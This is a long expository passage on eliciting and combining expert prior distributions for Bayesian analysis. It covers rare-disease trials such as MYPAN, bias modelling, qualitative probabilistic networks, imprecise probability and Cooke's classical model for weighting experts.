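*Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors computed from elicited histograms* (Thall, Ursino and colleagues, 2017) shows why a small trial might need experts. In its made-up example, 52% of 75 patients respond to one treatment and 64% of 85 respond to another. An ordinary statistical test finds no significant difference. To get non-overlapping 95% ranges for the two response rates, researchers would need about 540 patients, more than they could recruit for many rare diseases.

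Their real case was a French trial of two drugs for a kidney disease in children, with only 70 patients from 26 hospitals. The older drug can damage the bone marrow and the gonads. The newer one seemed safer, so doctors would prefer it if it worked about as well. Before the trial, 17 physicians each placed counters in bins to make one histogram per drug, showing their beliefs about the share of children who would avoid a relapse for two years. Thall and colleagues fitted a beta curve to each histogram. Beta curves suit proportions because they stay between 0% and 100%.

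A beta curve also shows how much weight the judgement will carry. In an example from Penn, an expert expects 35% of patients to respond, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The matching beta curve carries about as much weight as data from 22 patients. In a trial with about 35 children on each drug, a prior like this would supply more than a third of the information on each response rate.

Because each physician judged the two drugs separately, the histograms could not show how the two judgements were related. A physician who is too optimistic about one drug may also be too optimistic about the other, and then the errors partly cancel in the estimated difference between the drugs. Thall and colleagues had to build this link into their model without asking the physicians about it. To test the final conclusion, they proposed shifting the prior difference between the drugs, varying the prior's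 precision, and recalculating the result for each combination.

### Asking for conclusions from imagined results

Many experts can give a best guess more easily than a probability. In *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments*, Ouyang, Eng and colleagues (2024) therefore ask an expert what she would conclude from imaginary results, then work back to the prior that would lead to those conclusions.

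Suppose an expert thinks the distance stroke patients can walk in six minutes will not change over a year. She then imagines data from 10 patients showing an average gain of 10 metres, and says her new best guess would be 5 metres. Since she has moved halfway to the average in the data, she is giving her prior as much weight as 10 patients. If the change varies between patients with a standard deviation of 50 metres, her prior has a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √10, or about 16 metres. To be consistent, she should say 7.5 metres if the same gain came from 30 patients, and about 9 metres if it came from 100.

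Ouyang and colleagues tried this with ten clinicians who had not yet seen outcome data from a trial of an exercise programme for stroke patients. The clinicians estimated how walking distance would change over a year under usual care, which the researchers needed to separate the programme's effect from a general trend. Each clinician gave one estimate without data and 15 more after seeing imagined results from 10, 30 or 100 patients. A computer then found the normal prior that best matched each clinician's 16 answers.

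At first many answers were inconsistent. The typical gap between a clinician's answers and those implied by the best-fitting prior ranged from 1.2 to 21.7 metres. The clinician with the largest gap had apparently misunderstood the task. Ouyang and colleagues sent everyone feedback, and seven clinicians revised their answers. Of the five who started with gaps of about 6 metres or more, four reduced them to less than 4 metres.

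This improvement doesn't show that the new priors were closer to what the clinicians believed. They had learned from the feedback that a consistent answer lies between their first guess and the imagined data, and moves closer to the data as the number of patients grows. They may simply have applied this rule, and some said they felt under pressure to change their answers. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The most consistent clinician had a prior with a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres, which meant they were almost certain of no change.

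The method is useful for effects without precedent because the expert can practise updating her beliefs on imagined data before any real data exist. If she says that no imaginable study would change her mind about the direction, the analyst learns that her prior is one-sided while there is still time to question it.

Regulators still give elicited effects a limited role. In its draft guidance, the FDA lists expert consensus among the sources for a prior, but it discusses formal elicitation only as a way to decide how much weight to give earlier data. It also tells companies to fix the prior before the trial and to repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors.

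### Whether a single probability is justified

A poor prior does less harm if plenty of data will follow. Falconer and colleagues point out that sometimes almost none will, and that the literature on elicitation rarely discusses this case. They give the example of a company that wants to know how likely its new security system is to fail. A break-in would provide only one observation, and the company would probably change the system afterwards, so the old prior would no longer apply.

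Some critics think no single probability is justified in such cases. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can calculate a probability or estimate it from many similar cases, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for either. On this view, a 1% chance that plain packs increase smoking is false precision, because the experts had no way to tell 1% from 5% and the figure came mostly from the shape of a normal curve.

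The statistician Peter Walley developed an alternative in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He defined probabilities by betting, as Ramsey and de Finetti had, but allowed a person to refuse both sides of a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if a speed limit reduces injuries. Someone who would pay up to 40p for it, but would not sell it for less than 80p, has a lower probability of 40% and an upper probability of 80%. The gap between the two can be wide when there is little evidence and can narrow as the evidence improves.

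Ordinary choices sometimes fit this theory better than the standard one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the probability of black is below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above one third. No single probability fits both choices. Some theorists see this as a mistake, and others as a reasonable dislike of unknown odds.

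An analyst can replace the single prior with a set of priors and revise each one separately. The packaging experts' best estimates ran from −3 to 0, so the set could include every normal curve with a mean in that range and a standard deviation of 0.43. Before the analyst uses any data, the probability that the packs cut smoking by at least half a point ranges from 12% to almost 100%. After the analyst revises the priors with Chipty's estimate, it still ranges from 36% to almost 100%, and the expected fall is between 0.43 and 1.10 points.

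Suppose a government thinks the policy is worth its cost if the expected fall is more than 0.5 points. With the experts' single prior, the revised expected fall is 0.65 points, so the policy passes. With the set of priors, some give an expected fall above 0.5 points and others do not, so the government needs a further rule to decide. It could compare the options by their worst expected results, which would mean rejecting the policy, but the decision would then depend entirely on the most pessimistic prior.

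A larger set makes this problem worse. If the set included normal curves with every possible mean, no amount of data would narrow the conclusion, because for any result there would be a prior extreme enough to outweigh it. So someone has to choose the limits of the set. Checks for conflict between the prior and the data can help. They would flag a prior centred on −3, for example, because it fits Chipty's estimate very badly (*z* is about 5). *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference (2025)* notes that statisticians have discussed at length the connection between such conflicts and imprecise probability.

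Bayesians reply that the limits of a set are precise numbers too, and no easier to justify than a single prior. If an expert can't tell 1% from 5%, she probably can't say whether her upper probability should be 8% or 12%. They also argue that a government can't decline both sides of the bet as Walley's bettor can. It will either pass the law or not, and if it wants to maximise expected benefit, its choice implies that the expected fall is above or below the break-even point.

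This argument shows that the government has to choose, but not that it had a single probability in mind beforehand. Many Bayesians accept that one prior can mislead, and recommend repeating the analysis with several, as in the table above. When all the reasonable priors lead to the same decision, these Bayesians and Walley's followers have little to disagree about. When the priors lead to different decisions, a Bayesian can weight each prior and calculate an answer, but then she has to defend the weights.

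## Bayesian models of similar cases and of causal chains

Weighting analogues by similarity gives a single number. A hierarchical model also gives a range around that number, which the analyst can use as a prior distribution for the target case.

### Analogues as draws from one distribution

The model treats the effect in every case, including the target case, as a draw from one common distribution, usually a normal curve. The mean, μ, is the typical effect of laws of this kind, and the standard deviation, τ, measures how much the effect varies from place to place.

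Take again the three earlier laws that changed the share of drivers who speed by −0.5, −1.0 and −0.2 percentage points. Suppose the analyst treats these effects as exactly known and has a flat prior on μ, meaning that he considered every value of μ equally plausible beforehand. His best estimate for a new town is then the simple average, −0.57. The new town's effect will differ from μ by an unknown amount, and three cases show only roughly what μ is. Combining the two uncertainties gives

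standard deviation for the new town = τ × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 1.15τ

| τ | Best estimate | 90% range | Chance that speeding rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | −0.57 | −0.95 to −0.19 | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | −0.57 | −1.33 to 0.19 | 11% |
| 0.8 | −0.57 | −2.09 to 0.95 | 27% |

All three past effects were reductions, yet the chance of an increase in the new town could be under 1% or over 25%, depending on τ. Three cases are too few to estimate τ precisely. An ordinary 95% interval for τ from these effects runs from 0.21 to 2.5, and at the top of that interval the chance of an increase is 42%. If the analyst uses a standard vague prior for τ instead of fixing it, the chance is 17%.

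A τ of 0.2 is slightly too low for these data, but only because the analyst assumed he knew the effects exactly. If each effect was an estimate with a standard error of 0.35, chance could explain most of the differences between them, and a τ of 0.2 would fit well. The probability of an increase would then be about 3%.

Someone therefore has to judge how large τ is. Experts rarely have a view on the standard deviation of a distribution of effects, but they may be able to say how much the effects of the same law would typically differ between two similar towns. In half of all such pairs of towns, the effects differ by less than about 0.95τ, so an expert who gives 0.4 as the middle value for this difference implies a τ of about 0.4.

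Röver (2024), in *Prior distributions from meta-analytic predictions*, points out that statistical tests rarely detect variation between studies when there are only a few studies, and recommends expecting some variation anyway. He also describes how to estimate τ without experts, by fitting a larger model to many past meta-analyses, each with its own τ, and predicting the τ of the next one. Medicine has large collections of meta-analyses to use for this, but an analyst working on speed limits would probably find far fewer.

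One of Röver's examples uses 11 past trials in transplant patients. Treatment failed in an average of 21% of control-group patients, and the 95% range for this average was 18% to 25%. The range for a new trial was wider, 13% to 31%, because trials differ. As a prior for the new trial, the 930 past patients provided only about as much information as 153 patients in the trial itself. When the new trial's control group had a failure rate of 19%, the model moved the estimate to 21%, closer to the earlier trials. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average shrinkage. This example estimates a baseline failure rate, but the same model works for effects.

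### When the new case is known to be different

A hierarchical model assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect a larger effect in one case than in another. Experts on a law without precedent often do have such a reason. If police in the new town rarely enforce speed limits, the limit will probably have a smaller effect there than in the other towns, and treating that effect as one more draw from the same distribution would leave out this information.

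The analyst can instead ask an expert to judge the difference. Suppose the expert thinks weak enforcement will make the effect 0.2 points smaller, give or take 0.2. With a τ of 0.4, the estimate moves from −0.57 to −0.37 and the chance of an increase in speeding rises from 11% to 23%. Röver also recommends mixing the prior with a vague one in case the assumption of exchangeability is wrong. Checking for conflict with the new data can help too, but he warns that the check will probably have little power. It also can't be done for an unprecedented effect, because there are no new data.

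Power priors are a simpler way to discount old data. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data (how well each possible effect predicts them) to a power between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes's theorem. A power of 0.25 makes 100 old patients count as 25. If an earlier trial found an effect of −0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, the same power doubles the standard error to 0.4.

A power prior leaves the estimate at −0.8, so it cannot represent a belief that the old result is too large or too small. It also sets no upper limit on the weight a study can receive. A study of a million people in another country would count as 250,000 people, although no study there, however large, can show exactly what would happen here.

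The choice of power is often arbitrary, and schemes that weight studies by quality have the same problem. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes one by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, registry studies 0.5 and case series 0.2, whatever the details of the study. In one of the trials that Morgan and colleagues reviewed, an expert ranked earlier studies by relevance.

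### Judging each study's bias

In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues developed a method for eliciting judgements of the direction and size of each study's bias. They applied it to anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with rhesus-negative blood. If such a woman carries a rhesus-positive baby, she may develop antibodies that endanger her later pregnancies. British hospitals already gave anti-D after the birth, and the question was whether to offer it routinely during pregnancy as well.

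Eight studies had compared the two policies, but only one was a randomised trial, and many used different doses or different groups of women. The official British appraisal had relied mainly on the two most relevant studies. Turner and colleagues wanted to use all eight, with corrections, in four steps:

1. Define the target question, including the population, treatment, comparison and outcome.
2. For each study, describe an ideal version of it, without flaws in its design or conduct.
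3. Compare the real study with the ideal one to find internal biases.
4. Compare the ideal study with the target question to find external biases, such as a different dose.

External bias is the familiar problem with analogues.

For most biases, each assessor imagines that the treatment does nothing and gives a 67% range for the effect the study might still appear to show because of that bias. Suppose an assessor thinks that one bias alone could make the risk among treated women look like 0.4 to 0.8 times the risk among the others. On the method's logarithmic scale, this is a bias of −0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.35. A Swedish study in the set found an odds ratio of 0.24, meaning that the odds of developing antibodies were 24% as high with the injection as without it. Subtracting this bias would change the ratio to 0.43 and widen its 95% range.

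Other biases are proportional to the effect. For example, a larger dose than the target dose exaggerates a real effect but cannot create one. To correct for a proportional bias, the assessor judges by what factor the study over- or understates the effect. Unlike the first kind of bias, which Turner and colleagues call additive and which can change an effect's direction, a proportional bias changes only its size.

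Four assessors, all of them authors of the paper, judged every bias in all eight studies. The Swedish study had compared treated women with women from earlier years. Adjusting for bias raised its odds ratio from 0.24 to 0.37 and widened its already wide 95% range from 0.05–1.10 to 0.03–4.68. The combined odds ratio for the eight studies went from 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). Its variance, the square of the standard error, almost tripled, but the evidence that the injections worked remained strong. Using one assessor's judgements at a time gave ratios between 0.25 and 0.31.

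That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the four had discussed the studies before making their judgements. Turner and colleagues also treated the biases as independent, but they acknowledge that studies probably share some of them, in which case the final range should be even wider. In a later application, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, three statisticians and an obstetrician judged internal biases, and four specialists in the treatment judged external ones.

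In *Agreement between data-based and opinion-based predictions of biases affecting randomised trials*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues used a large collection of meta-analyses to test whether people can judge bias. For each of four kinds of flaw, they took 30 meta-analyses and picked from each the two trials that a statistical model estimated to be most and least biased. Assessors read summaries of the trials' designs and said which trial was more biased. In 68% of their answers they called the two equally biased, although the researchers had chosen the pairs to be as different as possible. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time for two of the flaws, but only 59% and 56% for the others, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the model's estimates, which are also uncertain. All four flaws were internal, so the test provides no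 evidence on whether people can judge external bias, which matters most for an effect without precedent.

### A trial in a rare childhood disease

The MYPAN trial combined judgements about an effect with judgements about an analogue. It concerned polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million and is usually fatal if untreated. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, works but can cause infertility and cancer. Doctors hoped that a safer drug, mycophenolate, would work almost as well. They would prefer it unless its remission rate was more than 10 percentage points lower. According to *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues, 2015), a conventional trial would have needed 513 children on each drug and taken well over 30 years. The researchers instead planned for 40 children in total.

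Fifteen specialists met for two days. They practised by estimating the proportion of pink blocks in a jar and watching a computer update their estimates as volunteers drew samples. Each expert then answered four questions privately, and after a discussion the group settled on these answers:

- The most likely remission rate on cyclophosphamide was 70%.
- They were 75% sure that the true rate was above 50%.
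- The chance that mycophenolate had the higher rate was 30%.
- The chance that its rate was more than 10 points lower was also 30%.

The first two answers determine a beta distribution for the rate on cyclophosphamide, and the other two determine a normal distribution for the difference between the drugs, measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio. The distribution for cyclophosphamide held only as much information as data from about five patients, but the one for the difference held as much as data from 39 patients on each drug. The experts had little idea how many children would recover but were fairly sure that the drugs would perform similarly.

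This confidence is hard to justify from experience alone. To qualify, a specialist had to have seen an average of at least one case every two years, and at that minimum rate a doctor would need more than 150 years to see 78 patients. The experts could also draw on trials in adults. They had already reduced their certainty after seeing how many patients' worth of data it was equivalent to.

On the second day, the researchers described a recent trial, MYCYC, which had compared the same two drugs in 140 patients with a related disease, nearly all of them adults. Before revealing the results, which were not yet public, they asked the experts how remission rates in the trial would compare with those in children with polyarteritis nodosa. Asking first kept the experts from judging the trial's relevance by whether they liked its results. The experts gave a 55% chance that the remission rate on cyclophosphamide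 was higher in MYCYC, and a 25% chance that it was more than 10 percentage points higher in the children. Their answers for mycophenolate were 50% and 25%.

In *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014) used the experts' answers to set a distribution for the difference between the two trials. They did not use an ordinary hierarchical model because it would have treated the trials as exchangeable, which they considered unrealistic when the patients differed in known ways.

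In MYCYC, 74% of patients on cyclophosphamide and 73% on mycophenolate went into remission. Adding these results moved the most likely remission rates for the children to 74% and 71%. The 70 patients on each drug counted as only 12 for estimating the rate on cyclophosphamide and 9 per drug for comparing the two drugs. If the experts had been almost completely unsure how the two diseases compared, the data would have had almost no weight. If they had been fairly confident that cyclophosphamide worked better in the children, the most likely rate would have been 80%.

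MYPAN then recruited only 11 children between 2015 and 2018. The EU Clinical Trials Register's *An Open Label Randomised Controlled Trial of Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide* (2021) shows that eight of the participating hospitals enrolled nobody. Four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide went into remission. The final estimates were 71% and 75%, almost the same as before the trial.

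The trial report, *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, concludes that remission rates on the two drugs are similar. It acknowledges that this conclusion rests partly on prior opinion, but the prior for the comparison supplied about nine-tenths of the information. That prior was worth 48 patients on each drug, and the trial added five or six to each group. Even if the trial had recruited 40 children, the prior would have had a strong influence. Hampson and colleagues calculated that if remission rates were really 60% on mycophenolate and 70% on cyclophosphamide, their example decision rule would still recommend mycophenolate 29% of the time.

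The analogue's reported results also changed. *Update in the Management of ANCA-Associated Vasculitis*, a review of treatments for the related disease, gives MYCYC's remission rates as 67% on mycophenolate and 61% on cyclophosphamide, reversing the order the experts saw. Because the experts had discounted the trial so heavily, the new figures would probably have changed the comparison between the treatments only a little, though they would have lowered the expected rate on cyclophosphamide more.

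*Defining consensus opinion to develop randomised controlled trials in rare diseases* describes how other researchers copied the format for a meeting about a rare bone disease in children. MYPAN can't show whether the format produces accurate priors, because its data from 11 patients are compatible with almost any difference between the drugs.

### Signs along a causal chain

An expert with no good analogue for a whole law may still understand how it would work. In *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Wellman introduced a way to calculate with such knowledge even when it includes no numbers. The expert draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and marks it plus or minus. A plus means the cause makes the effect at least as probable as it would otherwise be, whatever the state of everything else in the network.

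Signs multiply along a path, so two minuses make a plus. When several paths lead from one variable to another, their signs add, but a plus and a minus give a question mark. The combined sign is unknown because either effect could be larger.

| First sign | Second sign | One after the other on a path | On two separate paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | + | + |
| − | − | + | − |
| + | − | − | ? |
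| + | 0 | 0 | + |
| ? | + | ? | ? |

Plain cigarette packs reduce the appeal of smoking (minus), and appeal increases smoking (plus), so this path has a minus sign. The packs may also lower prices (minus), and higher prices reduce smoking (minus), so the path through prices has a plus sign. Because the two paths have opposite signs, the sign of the total effect is a question mark. This matches the dispute between the policy's supporters and opponents, who mostly disagreed about the strength of the two paths.

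Signs alone can still answer some questions. If the government raises taxes enough to keep prices stable, the second path disappears and the total effect is negative. The interviewer had told the packaging experts to assume stable prices, which may help explain why they agreed on the direction of the effect.

Wellman gives a medical example in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*. A doctor can test for a disease, treat it, do both or do neither, and can make treatment depend on the test result, which gives eight formal strategies. Wellman assumed only that the test and the treatment each carry risks, that a positive result makes the disease more likely and that treatment makes a cure more likely. This was enough to rule out all but three strategies: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive. For example, testing everyone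 and then treating them all is worse than treating them all without the test, because the test adds risk and doesn't change who is treated. Choosing among the remaining three strategies requires numbers.

A question mark also tends to spread, because anything that depends on an ambiguous quantity usually becomes ambiguous too. *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* describes how one such sign can spread through most of a network, and proposes tracing the question marks back to the place where the opposing paths first meet, where more information would help.

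*Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* considers question marks that arise without opposing paths, because a cause raises the probability of an effect in some circumstances and lowers it in others. For example, a lower speed limit might reduce injuries where there is no other route but increase them where drivers can divert past a school. An expert who marks the arrow from the lower limit to injuries with a minus, because injuries usually fall, will get a definite answer that is wrong in some towns.

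Carter (2022) showed that the rules themselves contained a mistake. They assumed that an influence keeps its sign when someone reasons from effect back to cause, but this can fail when quantities can take more than two values, which makes many published inferences invalid in that case. The packaging example involves reasoning only from cause to effect, so it doesn't need this assumption.

### Adding sizes

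To resolve the packaging question, an expert has to judge how strong each path is. Suppose she thinks that the loss of appeal will reduce smoking by 1 percentage point, that prices will fall by 5%, and that each 1% fall in price raises smoking by 0.08 points. The path through prices then adds 0.4 points, so smoking falls by 0.6 points overall. If prices fell by more than 12.5%, smoking would rise overall.

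She can also give a standard deviation for each judgement, say 0.5 points for the effect of appeal, 3 percentage points for the fall in price and 0.03 for the response to price. If the three errors are independent, the net effect has a standard deviation of about 0.58 points and there is a 15% chance that smoking rises.

The two paths' effects on smoking may not be independent. If plain packs weaken brands more than the analyst expects, both the loss of appeal and the fall in price will be larger, and her two errors will partly cancel. With a correlation of −0.5 between the effects, the chance of a rise in smoking is about 8%. She therefore has to ask about the connection between them as well.

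One advantage of a causal chain is that each step can have its own analogues. Many countries had raised tobacco taxes, which provided plenty of data on how smokers respond to prices. An analyst could use a hierarchical model of past tax rises for that step and ask experts only about the other steps.

A full Bayesian network replaces every sign with probabilities. For each variable, the expert gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. In a small network with yes-or-no variables, the outcome might be whether smoking falls faster than its existing trend. With plain packs, the expert gives an 80% chance that appeal drops and, independently, a 40% chance that prices fall. She then gives the chance of the outcome under each of the four combinations of appeal and price.

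| | Prices hold | Prices fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appeal drops | 90% | 60% |
| Appeal unchanged | 50% | 20% |

Weighting these four figures by how likely each situation is gives a 70% chance of a faster decline with plain packs. Without them, she thinks appeal would not change and prices would have a 10% chance of falling, which gives 47%. By her estimates, the packs raise the probability of a faster decline by 23 percentage points. A colleague agrees with the table but thinks the packs have only a 30% chance of reducing appeal and a 90% chance of lowering prices. He gets 35%, so he concludes that the packs make a faster decline less likely, even though both experts would draw the same arrows with the same signs.

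The number of probabilities to judge doubles with each yes-or-no cause, so a variable with five causes needs 32 and one with ten needs 1,024. Liu and Wellman, in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, therefore suggest starting with the sign of each influence, positive or negative, and adding numbers only until the direction of the overall effect is clear. They also prove that in the worst case this is no easier than using numbers throughout.

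### How errors build up

Errors multiply along a chain just as effects do. If an expert overstates each of five steps by 20%, her final answer is about 2.5 times the true value, although no single step looks unreasonable. Suppose instead that her 90% range for each step extends a factor of 1.5 either way. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the whole chain extends a factor of about 2.5 either way. If all five errors go in the same direction, perhaps because she is optimistic about the policy in general, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 7.6.

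Doubts about direction build up too. An expert who is 90% sure of each sign in a chain of four steps, with independent errors, should be only about 70% sure of the sign of the whole chain. This figure includes the chance that wrong signs cancel out.

A missing path can distort the estimate more than a badly judged one, because no range in the model covers it. If plain packs also encouraged smuggling, and this added another 0.7 points to smoking, the estimate of −0.6 would become +0.1. Before anyone draws the network, an analyst can ask experts to list reasons why the policy might backfire, but can't check that the list is complete. Estimating the total effect from analogues avoids part of this problem, because the effects of earlier tobacco laws on smoking included every path that operated in those places, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

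A network can also make vague judgements look exact. In the small example, moving each of the six probabilities for a country with plain packs by 10 points in the least favourable direction lowers the 70% to 53%, and moving them all the other way raises it to 87%. An analyst who reports only the 70% can be accused of false precision. Wellman answered this objection by arguing that a conclusion based on signs cannot depend on unreasonable precision, but for plain packs the signs left the direction of the effect undetermined.

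## Combining experts, and tests on questions with known answers

A panel of experts produces several distributions, but most models and decisions need one. There is no standard way to combine them. Morgan and colleagues reviewed 41 publications on clinical trials and counted ten methods. The choice of method mainly affects the width of the final distribution, which determines how sure the analyst is of the effect's direction.

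### Averaging ranges or averaging distributions

The easiest method is to average the experts' quantiles (their lower limits, medians and upper limits), but this can give badly wrong results when experts disagree. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and contains only values that both thought unlikely.

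The analyst can instead use a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the experts give to each possible value. In the example, half of the probability stays around 0 to 1 and half around 10 to 11, so the combined 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11. The combined chance of a rise is also the average of the experts' chances. If nine of ten experts put it at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%, the pool gives about 6%.

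Averaged ranges have a poor record. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) covers 33 panels that answered questions with known answers. In 18 panels, the averaged ranges fitted the truth so badly that a standard test would reject them at the 5% level. Averaged distributions failed the same test in only one panel.

The method of combining experts' answers matters even when only a best estimate is needed. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533 because a few very high answers pulled the average up, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 such questions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as taking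 the median of the averaged distributions.

### The packaging experts again

In *Impact of plain packaging of tobacco products on smoking*, Pechey and colleagues describe their method as linear pooling, but their headline range runs from the median of the experts' lower limits to the median of their upper limits. That range implies a standard deviation of 0.43 points and a 1% chance that smoking rises.

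Averaging the distributions would add the disagreement between experts. The study does not state how much their best estimates varied, but it gives the median of 32 estimates a standard error of about 0.16. If the estimates follow a normal curve, this standard error is 1.25 times their standard deviation divided by √32, so the standard deviation is about 0.72. The variance of a linear pool is the average variance within experts plus the variance between them, so

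pooled standard deviation = √(0.43² + 0.72²) ≈ 0.84

A normal curve this wide, centred on −1, gives a 12% chance that smoking rises, or roughly one in eight.

That figure is probably too high. No expert's best estimate was an increase, but a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.72 would put about 8% of the best estimates above zero. At least half of the experts gave ranges that ended at or below zero, which means they put the chance of an increase below 1%. For the average to reach 12%, the other experts would have to average more than 20%. The correct figure for the pool is probably between 1% and 12%, and a government worried about backfiring might respond very differently to a 1% chance than to a 12% chance.

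### Multiplying distributions, or treating experts as data

An analyst can also multiply the experts' distributions and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. This makes sense if each expert has separate evidence, because more evidence should make the conclusion more certain. If the distributions of 32 packaging experts each have a standard deviation of 0.43, their product has a standard deviation of only 0.08. It would put almost all the probability on an effect between −1.2 and −0.8, although the experts' best estimates ran from −3 to 0.

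A milder version takes the geometric mean of the curves, which leaves the standard deviation at 0.43 if they are all equally wide. It suits experts who have the same information. Under both versions, one expert can rule out an outcome for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

In a Bayesian model, the analyst treats the experts' statements as data. Each best estimate is like a reading from an imperfect instrument, and the analyst needs a prior and a model of the instruments' errors. The hard part is judging how far the experts' errors are related. The spread of 0.72 shows how much the packaging experts differed from one another, but if they all overestimated the effect by the same amount, the spread would be no larger. If ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, and the analyst starts with a flat prior, then

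variance of the final estimate = 0.72² × (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) + 1/32)

The first term in the brackets is the shared error, which does not shrink as the panel grows. The table compares the methods, with a mean of −1 in every row.

| Method | Standard deviation | Chance that smoking rises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging ranges | 0.43 | 1% |
| Averaging distributions | 0.84 | 12% |
| Multiplying distributions | 0.08 | Practically zero |
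| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 1% |
| Bayesian model, ρ = 0 | 0.13 | Practically zero |
| Bayesian model, ρ = 0.39 | 0.59 | 5% |
| Bayesian model, ρ = 0.7 | 1.11 | 18% |

The same 32 interviews can therefore support either near-certainty or serious doubt about the direction, depending on the correlation assumed. Answers to a single question can't show which correlation is right.

### Why a large panel may know little more than a small one

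Researchers can measure the correlation between experts by using questions with known answers. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) used 40 panels with 698 experts and 586 questions. He noted where the truth fell in each expert's distribution for each question and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. He points out that scientists on a panel have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other.

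When errors are equally large and equally correlated, averaging *n* experts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, ten experts are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, 32 to 2.4 and 100 to 2.5. The correlation for the packaging experts could be higher, because they had all received the same review and many reasoned from the same analogues.

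Agreement between experts is also weak evidence that they are right. Cooke looked at whether experts' 90% ranges contained the true value on the same questions. Experts who matched their colleagues more closely tended to be better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were poorly calibrated. The packaging experts' agreement that smoking would not rise could therefore reflect shared knowledge or a shared mistake.

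### How the classical model weights experts

If some experts are much better than others, the analyst could give the better ones more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method for this in the late 1980s, now known as the classical model. The analyst tests each expert on seed questions, whose answers are already known, and sets the weights by formula. Calleo (2026) sets out the calculations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

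1. **Seed questions.** Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten seed questions from the same field. For every question she gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
2. **Calibration score.** The analyst counts how often the truth fell into each bin. If *s* is the observed share for a bin and *p* is its stated probability, the mismatch is the sum of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four bins. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2 × (number of seed questions) × (mismatch) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.
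3. **Information score.** The analyst compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over a range that covers every expert's quantiles and the truth, plus a margin of 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this range that a bin takes up, her score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *r*), averaged over the questions. Narrower distributions score higher.
4. **Weights.** Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. Anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.
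5. **Combination.** The final distribution is the average of the experts' distributions, using these weights.

Suppose a cautious expert and a bold one each answer ten seed questions. The truth falls into the cautious expert's four bins 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. It falls into the bold expert's bins 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of his ten 90% ranges miss it, and his calibration score is 0.002. On a scale of 0 to 100, her typical quantiles are 20, 40 and 70, for an information score of 0.39. His are 30, 40 and 55, a range half as wide, for an information score of 0.97. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.27 for her and 0.002 for him, so she gets more than 99% of the weight even before any cut-off is applied.

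As in this example, calibration usually affects the weights much more than information does. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores differ much less, so one or two experts often get nearly all the weight. In one study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, a single expert got 98% of the weight. If Pechey and colleagues had used this method, their final estimate could have been one person's view, anywhere between −3 and 0.

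Ten questions also make a weak test. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true value only six times out of ten, with two misses on each side, scores 0.10 and would pass at the 5% level.

### Do the weights help?

Early comparisons found that weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that these comparisons judged the weights using the same formula and seed questions that had produced them. A method tested this way is almost certain to do well.

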